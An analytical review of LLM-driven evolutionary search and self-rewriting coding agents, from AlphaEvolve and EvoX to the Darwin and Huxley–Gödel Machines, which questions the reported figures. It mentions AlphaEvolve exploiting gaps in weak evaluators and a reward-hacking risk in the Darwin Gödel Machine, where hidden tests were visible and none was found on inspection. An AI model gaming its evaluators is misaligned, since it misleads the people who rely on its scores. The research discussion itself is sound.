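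Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), published a year after the launch, reports much wider use. Google now regularly uses the system in designing its next generation of AI chips. AlphaEvolve also found better rules for managing cached data in two days, where earlier efforts had taken months, and the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Outside computing, it helped cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30 percent. It also raised the share of power-grid problems for which a trained model finds a workable solution from 14 to over 88 percent. These are company figures, published with little detail about how they were measured. They show that one fixed strategy is useful in many fields, but the account gives no new figure for how long the loop through Gemini takes. Google made the system generally available to customers in July 2026,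 according to an update to *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025).

### What mathematicians had to supply

Georgiev and colleagues, who include the mathematician Terence Tao, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems and reported both failures and successes. The group is not entirely independent, since one member, Adam Zsolt Wagner, also worked on the original AlphaEvolve paper. The system matched the best known result in most cases, improved on it in several and fell short in others. Setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours.

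Georgiev and colleagues found that runs with 20 parallel threads broke a record much sooner than runs with two, but used more calls to the language model in total, so the right number of threads depends on whether the user wants to save time or money. On the same fairly easy problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one and still beat the published bound for a few dollars. Runs that mixed in a cheap model sometimes did better than runs with only the strongest models. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the weaker model's ideas, though worse on average, added variety. But on a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

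AlphaEvolve worked best where small changes to a candidate produced small changes in its score. In the problem of arranging cylinders so that they all touch each other, an evaluator that counts touching pairs gives the same score to a near miss and to an arrangement that is far off. Georgiev and colleagues used the distances between the cylinders instead, so the score improved as an arrangement got closer to a solution. AlphaEvolve also exploited gaps in weak evaluators. For example, if a function has to be positive everywhere but the evaluator checks only selected points, a candidate can break the rule between those points and still pass.

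Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding results that were within reach but nobody had had time to work out. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

AlphaEvolve also did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. The clearest example is its search for the smallest possible Nikodym sets in a finite plane with $q^2$ points. For every point in the plane, such a set must contain all the other points of some line through it. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of $q\log q$ points. The researchers then told it that a set could leave out about $q^{3/2}$ points, without saying how to build one. It immediately found much smaller sets and eventually reached that size. For $q = 10{,}201$, ignoring constant factors, $q\log q$ is about 94,000 points and $q^{3/2}$ is about 1,030,000.

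Both runs used the same exploration strategy. An adaptive strategy might have detected that the first run had stalled, but it would not have detected that a much better answer existed. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve also helped the mathematicians by proposing a promising but complicated construction, which they simplified by hand into a better one.

Other users report that much of the work is choosing the right question. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to algebraic geometry and reports that the most time-consuming part was revising the setup until the score matched the mathematical goal. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a paper on how mathematicians use the system, finds that users' first statement of a problem often isn't in a form that AlphaEvolve can solve well. The few hours of preparation that Georgiev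 and colleagues report may therefore be typical only of problems that already have a natural score.

People also choose the search settings. Georgiev and colleagues say a significant step towards autonomy would be for AlphaEvolve to choose these settings itself and adapt its search strategy as it runs.

### How far scale carries a fixed strategy

A less demanding alternative is to keep a simple fixed strategy and give it more evaluations. Ye, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-driven Scaling for Scientific Discovery*, test this with a system called SimpleTES. It runs several lines of search in parallel, refines each one using the evaluator's feedback, and at each step keeps the best of a small batch of proposals. With 1,200 evaluations and four proposals per step, it could run ten lines of 30 steps or 30 lines of ten steps.

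A hand-written rule selects which earlier solutions go into the next prompt. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes this rule as related to the bandit rules, but also crediting a solution for the success of its descendants. A scheduling program that scores 40 would therefore gain value once it led to one that scores 90, provided the search had kept working on it long enough.

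Ye and colleagues tested SimpleTES on 21 problems in six fields, using OpenAI's freely available gpt-oss models. They report that it consistently beat both stronger language models and more elaborate search systems. It more than doubled the speed of LASSO, a widely used statistical method, and reduced the extra operations needed to run programs on quantum computers by 24.5 percent. It also found constructions for the Erdős overlap problem that beat the best known results. Later systems have overtaken some of its solutions. For example, on a problem about sums and differences of numbers, *EvoDuet* (2026) reports 1.144999, compared with 1.144887 for SimpleTES.

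These results show that a fixed strategy can produce good results with modest models if it has enough evaluations and a good evaluator. They don't show that scale is all that matters, because the rule for choosing earlier solutions was also carefully designed. Ye and colleagues also trained models further on the records of successful searches, and the trained models then solved new problems that the original models could not. This training changes the improver but not the exploration strategy, and it is a more direct form of feedback than a faster kernel.

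*Test-Time Scaling for Scientific Equation Discovery* (Lin, Lim and colleagues, 2026) makes a more controlled comparison of several simple strategies, including independent attempts, step-by-step refinement, tree search and evolution. Each had the same budget for finding equations that fit a set of data. The choice of strategy mattered less than the width of the search, meaning how many candidates it develops side by side. This is evidence against putting great effort into an elaborate strategy, at least for problems of this kind. But the best width generally grew with the budget, so a width that suits a small search is likely to be too narrow for a large one. Haowei Lin and Di He worked on both this paper and SimpleTES.

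## EvoX: changing the strategy during a run

When a search with a fixed strategy stalls, someone has to notice, change the settings and start again. In EvoX, a language model responds to a stall by changing the strategy while the search is still running. Liu and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, published the system in February 2026.

### How a run works

For each new candidate, an EvoX strategy picks a parent program to modify, a type of change, and optionally some other past programs to show the language model as examples. The change can be a local refinement (a small edit, such as tuning a parameter), a structural variation (a redesign, such as switching to another family of algorithms), or a free-form variation (an edit of any size).

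The strategy is itself a piece of Python code, so a language model can rewrite it like any other program. A run repeats these steps:

1. EvoX notes the best score so far, $s_{\text{start}}$, and produces $W$ candidates under the current strategy. In the experiments, this window was a tenth of the budget, or 10 candidates out of 100.
2. It notes the new best score, $s_{\text{end}}$, gives the strategy a score $J$, and stores both with a description of the population.
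3. If the best score rose by at least a set threshold, the strategy stays in place.
4. If it rose by less, EvoX picks an earlier strategy, favouring those with a high $J$, and a language model rewrites it. The prompt includes other strategies that did well or that faced a similar population.
5. EvoX checks that the new code is valid and switches to it. If every attempt fails the check, the old strategy continues.

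The description of the population covers the spread of scores, the number of steps since the last significant improvement, and how often the search has used each parent. If recent candidates all score about the same, for example, the model can respond with a strategy for making bolder changes. EvoX keeps all its candidates when it switches strategies, so the new strategy continues where the old one stopped.

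The score of a strategy is

$$J = \frac{(s_{\text{end}} - s_{\text{start}})\,\log(1 + s_{\text{start}})}{\sqrt{W}}$$

The first factor is the gain. The logarithm gives more weight to gains from a high starting score, where improvement is usually harder. A gain of 0.05 counts about 31 percent more when the starting score is 0.7 than when it is 0.5. Dividing by $\sqrt{W}$ penalises slow gains, but less than dividing by $W$ would. If one strategy gains twice as much as another in twice as many steps from the same starting score, its $J$ is about 41 percent higher, whereas dividing by $W$ would give both the same $J$.

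The logarithm has odd effects on some scales. When scores are in the thousands, it hardly changes as they rise, so late gains get almost no extra weight. When the starting score is zero, the logarithm is zero, so $J$ is zero whatever the gain. In one run that started at zero, the opening strategy gained 0.853, by far the largest gain of the run, but applying the formula to that whole phase gives a $J$ of 0.

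People chose this formula, the threshold and the window, and EvoX can't change them. EvoX therefore has one adaptive level with a fixed level above it.

### The signal-processing run

Liu and colleagues describe one run in detail. The task was to write a program that filters noise out of a changing signal. The score combined closeness to the true signal, smoothness, little delay, and few false changes of trend. Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote the candidates and GPT-5 wrote the strategies.

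| Strategy | Where parents came from | Type of change | Gain | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any program, with equal chances | Free-form | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| Greedy | The top programs | Free-form | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Multi-objective | Programs that rank high on different goals | Structural | 0.12 | 0.012 |
| Usage-based | Programs the search had neglected | Structural | 0.06 | 0.008 |
| Refining | The top programs | Local refinement | 0.03 | 0.004 |

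The gains are rounded from the published figures, and the $J$ values come from putting them into the formula. The $J$ values are approximate, partly because the paper's text and table give different phase lengths.

The random strategy produced simple moving averages and soon stopped improving. Greedy search refined the same filters and gained almost nothing. The multi-objective strategy then paired parents with examples that had the opposite strengths, so a prompt with a smooth but slow filter also contained one that reacted quickly. The model began to write hybrids of two more advanced methods, and the score rose by 0.119 at about step 48. When scores clustered again, EvoX asked for redesigns and switched to a UCB1-style rule that favoured rarely used parents, which raised the score by 0.056 at about step 70. Near the end, large changes mostly made programs worse, so the last strategy made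 small edits to the best programs and gained 0.022 at about step 96.

The final score, 0.743, was 34.1 percent above the static baseline. That baseline spends all 100 steps on EvoX's opening strategy, which chooses parents uniformly at random and makes free-form changes. The gain therefore shows that adapting beats keeping a crude strategy, but a good fixed strategy would be harder to beat. GEPA, the strongest rival system on this task, averaged 0.617 with Gemini against 0.735 for EvoX, a margin of 19 percent. With GPT-5 the result is unclear, because the paper reports two different averages for EvoX. The average in the main table, 0.711, is above GEPA's 0.689, but the one in the appendix, 0.658, is below it.

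The run also doesn't show that the timing of the switches mattered. The random baseline never includes requests for a redesign or a careful refinement, so part of EvoX's advantage may come from having those requests available. A fixed schedule that started with variety and ended with refinement might have done nearly as well. Two other runs in the paper, on packing circles and placing points, also ended with refinement. Running the same strategies in a preset order would separate the benefit of adapting from the benefit of having a better set of strategies, but none of the reported baselines does this.

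### The comparison with other systems

Liu and colleagues tested EvoX on 196 tasks: eight in mathematics, six in computer systems, ten from ALE-Bench-Lite (past programming contests), and 172 from Frontier-CS (open-ended computer science problems). Each system could normally produce up to 100 candidates per task. For the mathematics and computer systems tasks, they report the average and best results over three runs.

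EvoX had three main rivals. OpenEvolve is an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system designed to need fewer candidates, partly by rejecting new programs that are too similar to old ones. The system in *GEPA* (2025) has a language model diagnose in words what went wrong in earlier attempts. The system also draws on a "Pareto frontier", the set of attempts that no other attempt beats on every measure.

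EvoX did best on most tasks. On Frontier-CS its mean score was 62.6 out of 100, 22 percent above GEPA's, 24 percent above OpenEvolve's and 30 percent above ShinkaEvolve's. On the contest problems it averaged 1,958, against 1,915 for ShinkaEvolve and 1,875 for the solutions all the systems started from. In mathematics it matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published result on five of seven problems, though nobody outside Google knows how many candidates AlphaEvolve used.

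Liu and colleagues report that EvoX had the best average score on six of the eight mathematics problems with GPT-5, but their table supports only five, because OpenEvolve has the better average on a problem about functions that overlap with themselves. The count falls to four with the lower signal-processing score from the appendix. With Gemini, EvoX had the best average or tied for it on seven.

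An appendix gives the results of random sampling, EvoX's opening strategy, on the mathematics and systems tasks. These are the averages for the systems tasks with Gemini:

| Task | Random sampling | Best of the three rivals | EvoX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading parts of a model over processors | 0.1280 | 0.1272 | 0.1392 |
| Placing models on shared processors | 26.23 | 26.25 | 26.26 |
| Database queries with language models | 0.7380 | 0.7251 | 0.7278 |
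| Moving data between cloud regions (lower is better) | 630 | 708 | 624 |
| Scheduling database transactions | 4,037 | 4,109 | 4,268 |
| Repairing monitoring data | 0.918 | 0.954 | 0.938 |

Random sampling beat every rival on three of the six tasks, and on the database queries it also beat EvoX. With GPT-5 it matched or beat all three rivals on four tasks, and it was slightly better than EvoX at moving data between cloud regions (659 against 662). Liu and colleagues explain that a strong model sometimes writes such good candidates that how parents are chosen hardly matters. That is plausible, but it weakens the comparison with the rivals, because beating a system that loses to random sampling is weak evidence for the value of adapting. The random results cover only 14 of the 196 tasks and leave out Frontier-CS, where EvoX's lead looks most solid.

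*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* reaches a similar conclusion about ShinkaEvolve. One baseline samples many independent programs from a model and keeps the best. The other also gives the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran, whatever their scores, which is close to EvoX's opening strategy. With $20 per problem, the first baseline matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematics problems, and the second did so on six. With 50 programs per problem, each baseline beat it on eight of the ten ALE-Bench-Lite tasks. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per mathematics problem because of the cost, so the results on individual problems are uncertain.

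The same paper finds that the set-up of a search can matter more than the search itself. ShinkaEvolve found the best known circle packing in all three runs when its prompt included the usual expert hints, and in one of three without them. On another problem, AlphaEvolve and all the tested methods had lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers restated the problem to cover a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482. EvoX can't make that kind of change because it rewrites the search strategy but doesn't change how the problem is stated.

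The most direct test of whether changing the strategy helps is an ablation on the Heilbronn triangle problem, which asks for an arrangement of points that makes the smallest triangle between any three of them as large as possible. Liu and colleagues started EvoX from four strategies: beam search, which expands the best few candidates and drops the rest; best-of-N, which picks the best from a large batch; top-K, which keeps several good candidates; and MAP-Elites. The versions that kept their starting strategy all levelled off early, while the adaptive versions continued to improve. This comparison is fairer than the one with random sampling because people actually use the fixed strategies, but it covers only one task. EvoX passed a score of 0.031 on it for less than $1 in model costs, as GEPA did, while ShinkaEvolve needed $7.60 and OpenEvolve $15.40. ShinkaEvolve had a slightly better average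 than EvoX over three runs with GPT-5, 0.0319 against 0.0316.

### What a window of ten candidates can reveal

EvoX tries about five strategies in a single run of 100 candidates, whereas testing each strategy in full runs would take far more candidates. It uses fewer because it evaluates each strategy on a short stretch of one search. As a result, its evaluations are noisy and can miss effects that appear later.

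If one candidate in 20 beats the best score so far under a good strategy, the chance that none of the next ten does is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 percent, so EvoX would usually replace this strategy after one window. A window of 30 would cut the chance to about 21 percent, but a budget of 100 has room for only three such windows, so EvoX could test fewer strategies.

A longer window is also the only way for $J$ to include benefits that come late, and Liu and colleagues' circle-packing run suggests that such benefits exist. Random sampling raised the score from 0.364 to about 0.95. The next two strategies spread the search over neglected and lower-scoring programs and gained only 0.04 and 0.004. According to Liu and colleagues, the variety these phases preserved was critical to the next phase, when the model stopped moving circles one at a time and began to write programs that adjust all the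 circles together. If they are right, the third strategy's $J$ was far too low. It was about 0.0009, compared with 0.04 for random sampling, so EvoX would be unlikely to build on that strategy again. They may be wrong, since nobody reran the search without those phases to see whether the model still made the discovery.

*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence because it directly compares small and large archives in long runs of OpenEvolve with a small language model. An archive of 70 programs tended to improve faster at first, because the search returned to its best programs more often. After about 20,000 candidates it had almost stopped improving, while an archive of 10,000 programs was still improving and finished ahead. The larger archive also came with more separate populations and a bigger group of favoured top programs, so its size may not explain the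 whole difference. Even so, in any test that ended before the larger archive took the lead, the worse set-up would have looked better.

This is a bigger problem in searches of thousands of candidates, where a good strategy is most useful, than in a search of 100, where no benefit can come very late. Making the window a tenth of the budget helps somewhat, because the window then grows with the search, but the last strategies still have little time to produce a benefit.

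One remedy would be to credit a strategy for later successes that descend from its candidates. SimpleTES does this for individual solutions. EvoX has the data to do it for strategies because it records the parent of every program, but its published formula doesn't use that data.

Another option is to adapt less. *AdaEvolve* (2026) adjusts the search based on recent score improvements, much as ordinary training methods use the slope of the error. *EvoAlloc* (October 2026) still rewrites, but only the rules for dividing resources among candidates, using accumulated search and evaluation results.

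### Training the model during the search

EvoX changes the language model's input but not the model itself. Two other systems keep the exploration rules fixed and train the model on its own attempts during the search.

ThetaEvolve is one of them. At each step it picks 32 parents, generates 16 new programs from each, and uses the 512 scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. It also penalises the model for repeating a program already in the archive.

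Training made a large difference for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On circle packing, Wang and colleagues report that it averaged 2.35 after 200 steps with training and 2.10 after 600 steps without it. A stronger model with 8 billion parameters averaged 2.636 with or without training. To check whether the small model had merely learned to format its answers correctly, the researchers rewarded only correct formatting on another problem, and the model did no better than an untrained one.

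They also trained the small model for 150 steps on circle packing, then used it on other problems without further training. On average it did clearly better than the original model, and it often did as well as models trained on those problems. This is close to a swap test, with the old and new improvers working on the same tasks from the same starting programs. The result suggests that the model had learned something general about improving programs.

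*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes TTT-Discover, a system that trains a model only to solve a single problem, even if the model gets worse at everything else. A run takes 50 training steps, with 512 attempts per step, and costs around $500.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, which is the wrong target when only the best attempt counts. Suppose one way of writing programs always scores 0.6, while another scores 0.9 one time in ten and 0.4 otherwise. The first has the higher average, but only the second will ever reach 0.9. TTT-Discover instead maximises

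$$\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ controls how much the top scores count. With $\beta = 1$ the safe way still wins. With $\beta = 10$ the average of $e^{\beta R}$ is about 403 for the safe way and 859 for the risky one, so training favours the risky one. The system adjusts $\beta$ as it goes, because a high value makes early training unstable and a low one leaves almost nothing to learn from late in the run.

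TTT-Discover picks its starting points with a fixed rule related to the bandit formulas, but it rates an earlier candidate by the best result reached from it, not the average. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the parts separately on a competition to write a fast kernel, where the best human entry ran in 1,371 microseconds. With neither training nor reuse of earlier candidates, the best of 25,600 attempts took 5,352 microseconds. Training alone brought this to 5,274 and reuse alone to 2,061, while both together reached 1,203. So training helped little on this task unless the search also reused earlier candidates. A cruder reuse rule, which mostly takes the best candidate and explores a tenth of the time, still reached 1,329.

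Simple sampling was enough in some cases here too. On the Erdős overlap problem, 25,600 independent attempts gave a bound of 0.380906, better than AlphaEvolve's 0.380924. The full system reached 0.380876.

Training requires access to the model's weights and, in these experiments, many thousands of attempts. EvoX works with closed models and 100 candidates, and its strategies are code that people can read. Comparing the two approaches' scores directly is risky because their set-ups differ. Wang and colleagues corrected errors in AlphaEvolve's published evaluator for one problem and warn that their result is no longer comparable with AlphaEvolve's. Liu and colleagues' appendix nevertheless lists the two results side by side.

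The systems also differ in what they keep after a run. ThetaEvolve's trained model can start the next problem with an advantage. In the EvoX experiments, every run on a new problem began with random sampling again, so the system lost whatever it had learned about searching. Liu and colleagues could test whether those lessons are general by starting a new search with a strategy that worked on another problem and comparing it with random sampling on the same budget.

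## From the Gödel machine to the Darwin Gödel Machine: agents that rewrite their own code

EvoX can rewrite its search strategy, but not the human-written formula that scores each strategy. A coding agent could in principle go further, because it is a program whose job is to edit programs. But it is hard to tell a useful edit from a harmful one before the harmful one damages the agent. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed requiring a mathematical proof that an edit is useful, while the self-editing agents of 2025 and 2026 run tests instead.

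### Rewriting only after a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with two parts that run in parallel. One part does the ordinary work, such as controlling a robot, and can start out as any existing learning algorithm. The other part, a proof searcher, proposes new versions of the whole program, including itself, and tries to prove that switching to one of them would be beneficial.

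The proofs start from axioms stored in the program. These describe how the hardware moves from one step to the next, what people know about the environment, what each action costs, and what the initial code is. They also state the goal as a utility function $u$, for example the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The machine switches to a new version only after it has proved, in simplified notation,

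$$u(\text{switch now}) > u(\text{keep the current program}).$$

Keeping the current program means continuing to search, so the right-hand side of the inequality includes the value of any better rewrite the searcher might still find and accounts for the time needed to find it. Suppose a rewrite would bring 10 units of reward, while waiting would bring an expected 15 because the searcher could find a better one. A greedy search would accept the first rewrite, but the Gödel machine can't prove the inequality, so it waits. Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem follows almost directly. It states that whenever the machine switches, switching has a higher utility than waiting for an alternative.

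The same comparison determines, in principle, how much to explore. An experiment is worth running if running it has higher expected utility than not running it, even if the result turns out to be useless. One proof also covers a rewrite's effects on all later rewrites, so the machine doesn't need a separate improver for each level.

A rewrite is "optimal" here only relative to what the current searcher would otherwise do, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the best possible program. It also assumes that someone can write the goal as a formal function and that the axioms are consistent. If the axioms describe the environment wrongly, a valid proof can still lead the machine to make a harmful rewrite. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) distinguishes proving a rewrite useful from proving that the agent can now solve tasks that were previously beyond its resources.

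The machine also can't make some good rewrites. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it can't prove, and some of these may concern useful changes. Schmidhuber accepts this limit, arguing that people can't do much without a proof either. But people often adopt unproven improvements after trying them out.

Computing time is a more practical obstacle. The initial searcher runs proof-writing programs and gives longer ones a smaller share of the time. If these programs are built from ten equally likely instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets one part in $10^{20}$ of the time. Even if that program could write the needed proof in a microsecond, the searcher would take about three million years to produce it. Schmidhuber's guarantee about the speed of this search ignores constant factors, including this factor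 of $10^{20}$. The machine may later replace its searcher with a faster one, but the initial searcher still has to find the first proof.

Some changes would be easy to prove worthwhile. For example, doubling the speed of a subroutine without changing its output is almost always worth the moment it takes. Changes to an agent built on a language model are harder to prove worthwhile, because no usable axioms describe how the model will respond. A tool for running tests may improve one model's performance and worsen another's.

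### Benchmarks and an archive in place of proofs

That last example comes from *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025), which drops the proof requirement and has agents test their changes on coding benchmarks. Without the guarantee a proof would give, the search can get stuck at a local optimum. To reduce that risk, the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of working agents and can branch from any that hasn't reached a perfect score.

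The archive starts with one simple agent. It consists of a language model with two tools, one that runs commands and one that views files and overwrites them whole. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, written like a request to a software engineer.
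3. The parent makes the change in its own code, which produces a child.
4. The evaluator tests the child on ten coding tasks. If the child does well enough, it goes on to a larger set.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The design relies on Zhang and colleagues' assumption that an agent that gets better at the benchmark will also get better at improving itself, because editing an agent is a coding task.

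The choice of parent depends on an agent's score $\alpha$, the share of tasks it solves, and on $n$, the number of its children that can still edit code. Its weight is

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + n}$$

and its chance of selection is proportional to that weight. An agent that solves 50 percent of the tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 40 percent and has no children gets 0.27, so it is more than twice as likely to become the next parent. An agent at 20 percent with no children gets 0.05, which keeps it in play as a long shot.

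Zhang and colleagues ran the search for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix reported problems in real Python projects, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. That agent had scored 38 percent on the 50 tasks used to guide the search, and a drop like this is normal when the winner is chosen by score.

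The changes were sensible engineering. Agents learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, and to replace a specific piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file. Some made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best. That last change improves accuracy but uses more computation, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the better agents cost more to run, though not always.

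The improvements from the SWE-bench run carried over to a newer model and a different benchmark. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 percent. On Polyglot, which was not used in that search, the starting agent solved 14.2 percent of the tasks and the evolved agent solved 28.9 percent.

The agent from the Polyglot run had a much smaller lead over the starting agent when the benchmark or the model changed. On SWE-bench it reached 24.5 percent, against 20 for the starting agent. When Zhang and colleagues replaced its model with either of two Claude models, it beat the starting agent on Polyglot by only 1.3 and 1.2 points. They count this as evidence that the improvements generalise, but a more natural reading is that most of the improvements made up for weaknesses of o3-mini, the model that solved the tasks during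 that search.

The SWE-bench run also made reward hacking possible, because the diagnosing model could see the hidden tests for the failed task and could have suggested code that contained the answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and changes by hand and found no instances of this. The good results on Polyglot support this finding, since memorised SWE-bench answers would not help there.

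### How much comes from the self-rewriting

Zhang and colleagues also ran three reduced versions of the system. These are the best scores on the tasks that the searches used:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always continues from the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
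| Keeps the archive but always picks the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

In the second row, the starting agent does all the editing, so the agents in the archive get better at coding but never edit other agents. Most of the improvement didn't need recursion, since this version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench and letting the agents rewrite themselves added another 11.

The version without an archive did worst, but it is an unusually weak baseline because it accepts every working change, whether or not the change helps, and can never return to an earlier agent. The greedy version in the last row is a better test of exploration, because it keeps its best agent and differs from the full system only in never branching from weaker ones. It scored about 10 points lower than the full system on SWE-bench and 8 lower on Polyglot. In the full SWE-bench run, the best agent's lineage twice included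 an agent that scored lower than its parent, and greedy search would have abandoned that lineage.

These comparisons are inconclusive. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000, while the runs without self-rewriting or without an archive cost about $10,000 each, so the larger budget may explain part of the gap in performance. Zhang and colleagues report the spread between repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. They also didn't run a swap test between the starting agent and an evolved one, which would show directly whether agents that code better are also better at making improvements.

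The Darwin Gödel Machine does not change its language models' weights, the benchmark, the diagnosing step and its prompt, or the rules for keeping agents and choosing parents. Its exploration strategy is therefore fixed, even though the improver changes. Zhang and colleagues leave an editable strategy to future work, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits Hyperagents with making the procedure for modifying agents editable.

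### Choosing a parent by its descendants

The rule for choosing parents uses a high score as a sign that an agent can improve further. But an agent may score well because of a change that leaves little room for further progress, while a lower-scoring agent may have gained a better editing tool that helps all its descendants. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) calls the gap between an agent's score and its capacity for further improvement the "metaproductivity-performance mismatch".

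They measure that capacity over an agent's clade, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants. If $C(a)$ is the clade of agent $a$ at the end of the search and $U$ is an agent's true success rate, then the clade metaproductivity of $a$ is

$$\text{CMP}(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a' \in C(a)} U(a')\right],$$

the expected quality of the best agent in the clade. Nobody can know this value during the search, so the Huxley–Gödel Machine estimates it by pooling test results:

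$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{tests passed by all agents in } C(a)}{\text{tests taken by all agents in } C(a)}.$$

A small family tree with invented numbers shows the effect. The starting agent has two children, A and B, and each has two children.

| Agent | Parent | Own tests passed | Own score | Clade's tests passed | Clade score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 4 of 20 | 20% | 46 of 110 | 42% |
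| A | Start | 10 of 20 | 50% | 15 of 40 | 38% |
| A1 | A | 3 of 10 | 30% | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| A2 | A | 2 of 10 | 20% | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| B | Start | 8 of 20 | 40% | 27 of 50 | 54% |
| B1 | B | 6 of 10 | 60% | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| B2 | B | 13 of 20 | 65% | 13 of 20 | 65% |

A has a higher score than B, and each has two working children, so the Darwin Gödel Machine would pick A almost twice as often as B. But both of A's children are worse than their parent, and both of B's are better. B therefore has a much higher clade score than A, and even the starting agent's clade score is higher than A's.

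The Huxley–Gödel Machine chooses the next parent by Thompson sampling, a bandit method, rather than always picking the agent with the highest clade score. It draws a random value for each agent from the range of success rates that its clade's results make plausible, and the agent with the highest draw becomes the parent. In this tree, B's draw would beat A's about 94 percent of the time, though B2 would be the most likely parent overall. The draws vary less as the budget runs out, so the search explores less towards the end.

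The estimate has two limits. For an agent without children, such as B2, the clade score equals the agent's own score, so the method can't identify a promising new agent until it has descendants. The estimate is also an average, so a clade with one excellent agent and many poor ones can get a mediocre score. Wang and colleagues reduce this second problem by testing strong agents more often, which gives those agents more weight in the average. In the example, B2 has 20 tests and B1 has 10.

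The system also tests agents one task at a time and decides after each test whether to continue testing or create a new agent. It adds an agent whenever $N^{0.6}$ is at least as large as the number of agents, where $N$ is the number of tests so far. This rule allows about 55 agents after 800 tests, while testing every agent on 60 tasks would allow only 13 agents in the same number of tests.

### What the descendants predict

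To check for the mismatch, Wang and colleagues used finished searches to compare each method's guide with the best score an agent's descendants reached. They left the most closely related results out of the clade estimate so that it wouldn't already contain the answer. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's guide and 0.78 for the clade estimate. On Polyglot, the figures were 0.38 and 0.63.

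These figures give more weight to agents with more tests. Without that weighting, the advantage on SWE-bench shrinks to 0.51 versus 0.41, while on Polyglot it grows to 0.87 versus 0.36. The mismatch seems real, but its size depends a lot on how one measures it.

Wang and colleagues then compared three systems from the same starting agent, with 800 tests each. The third was SICA, which *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes as the first fully self-referential coding agent to edit its whole codebase.

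| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Processor-hours | Polyglot | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley–Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

On SWE-bench, the lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is two tasks out of 60, and all 60 come from two software projects, Django and Sphinx. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* reports a similarly narrow lead for a later system, Group-Evolving Agents, whose fifth-best agent scored 58.3 percent, compared with 56.7 percent for the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent. Gaps this small could easily reverse in another run.

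The saving in time is much larger, but only part of it comes from the clade measure. The Huxley–Gödel Machine also starts a new test or edit as soon as a processor is free, which could speed up other searches too. Processor-hours don't include the charges for calls to language models, so they can't be compared with the $22,000 cost of the original Darwin Gödel Machine run.

A larger experiment provides better evidence that the improvements are real. In a search that used 8,000 tests on the full SWE-bench Verified, an agent built on GPT-5 mini improved from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. Wang and colleagues then tried it on 207 tasks from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, that the search had not used. It solved 40.1 percent, compared with 34.8 percent for its starting version. SWE-agent, a leading agent designed by people, solved one task fewer with the same model, or 39.6 percent. Wang and colleagues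 call this "human-level" performance, meaning that the agent matches agents designed by people, not that it codes as well as a person.

They also prove that a system with access to the true clade metaproductivity could reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that each rewrite uses one unit of the budget, and that proofs use none. Schmidhuber's original machine has a single life, and the time it spends on proofs takes up part of that life. The theorem is a good reason to consider an agent's descendants, but it doesn't show that an average over a few dozen tests comes close to the true value.

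The Huxley–Gödel Machine partly solves a problem that EvoX leaves open, because it gives an agent credit for its descendants' successes several generations later. But its strategy is still fixed, since people chose the formula for assigning credit and the agents can't edit it.

### Letting the evaluator evolve

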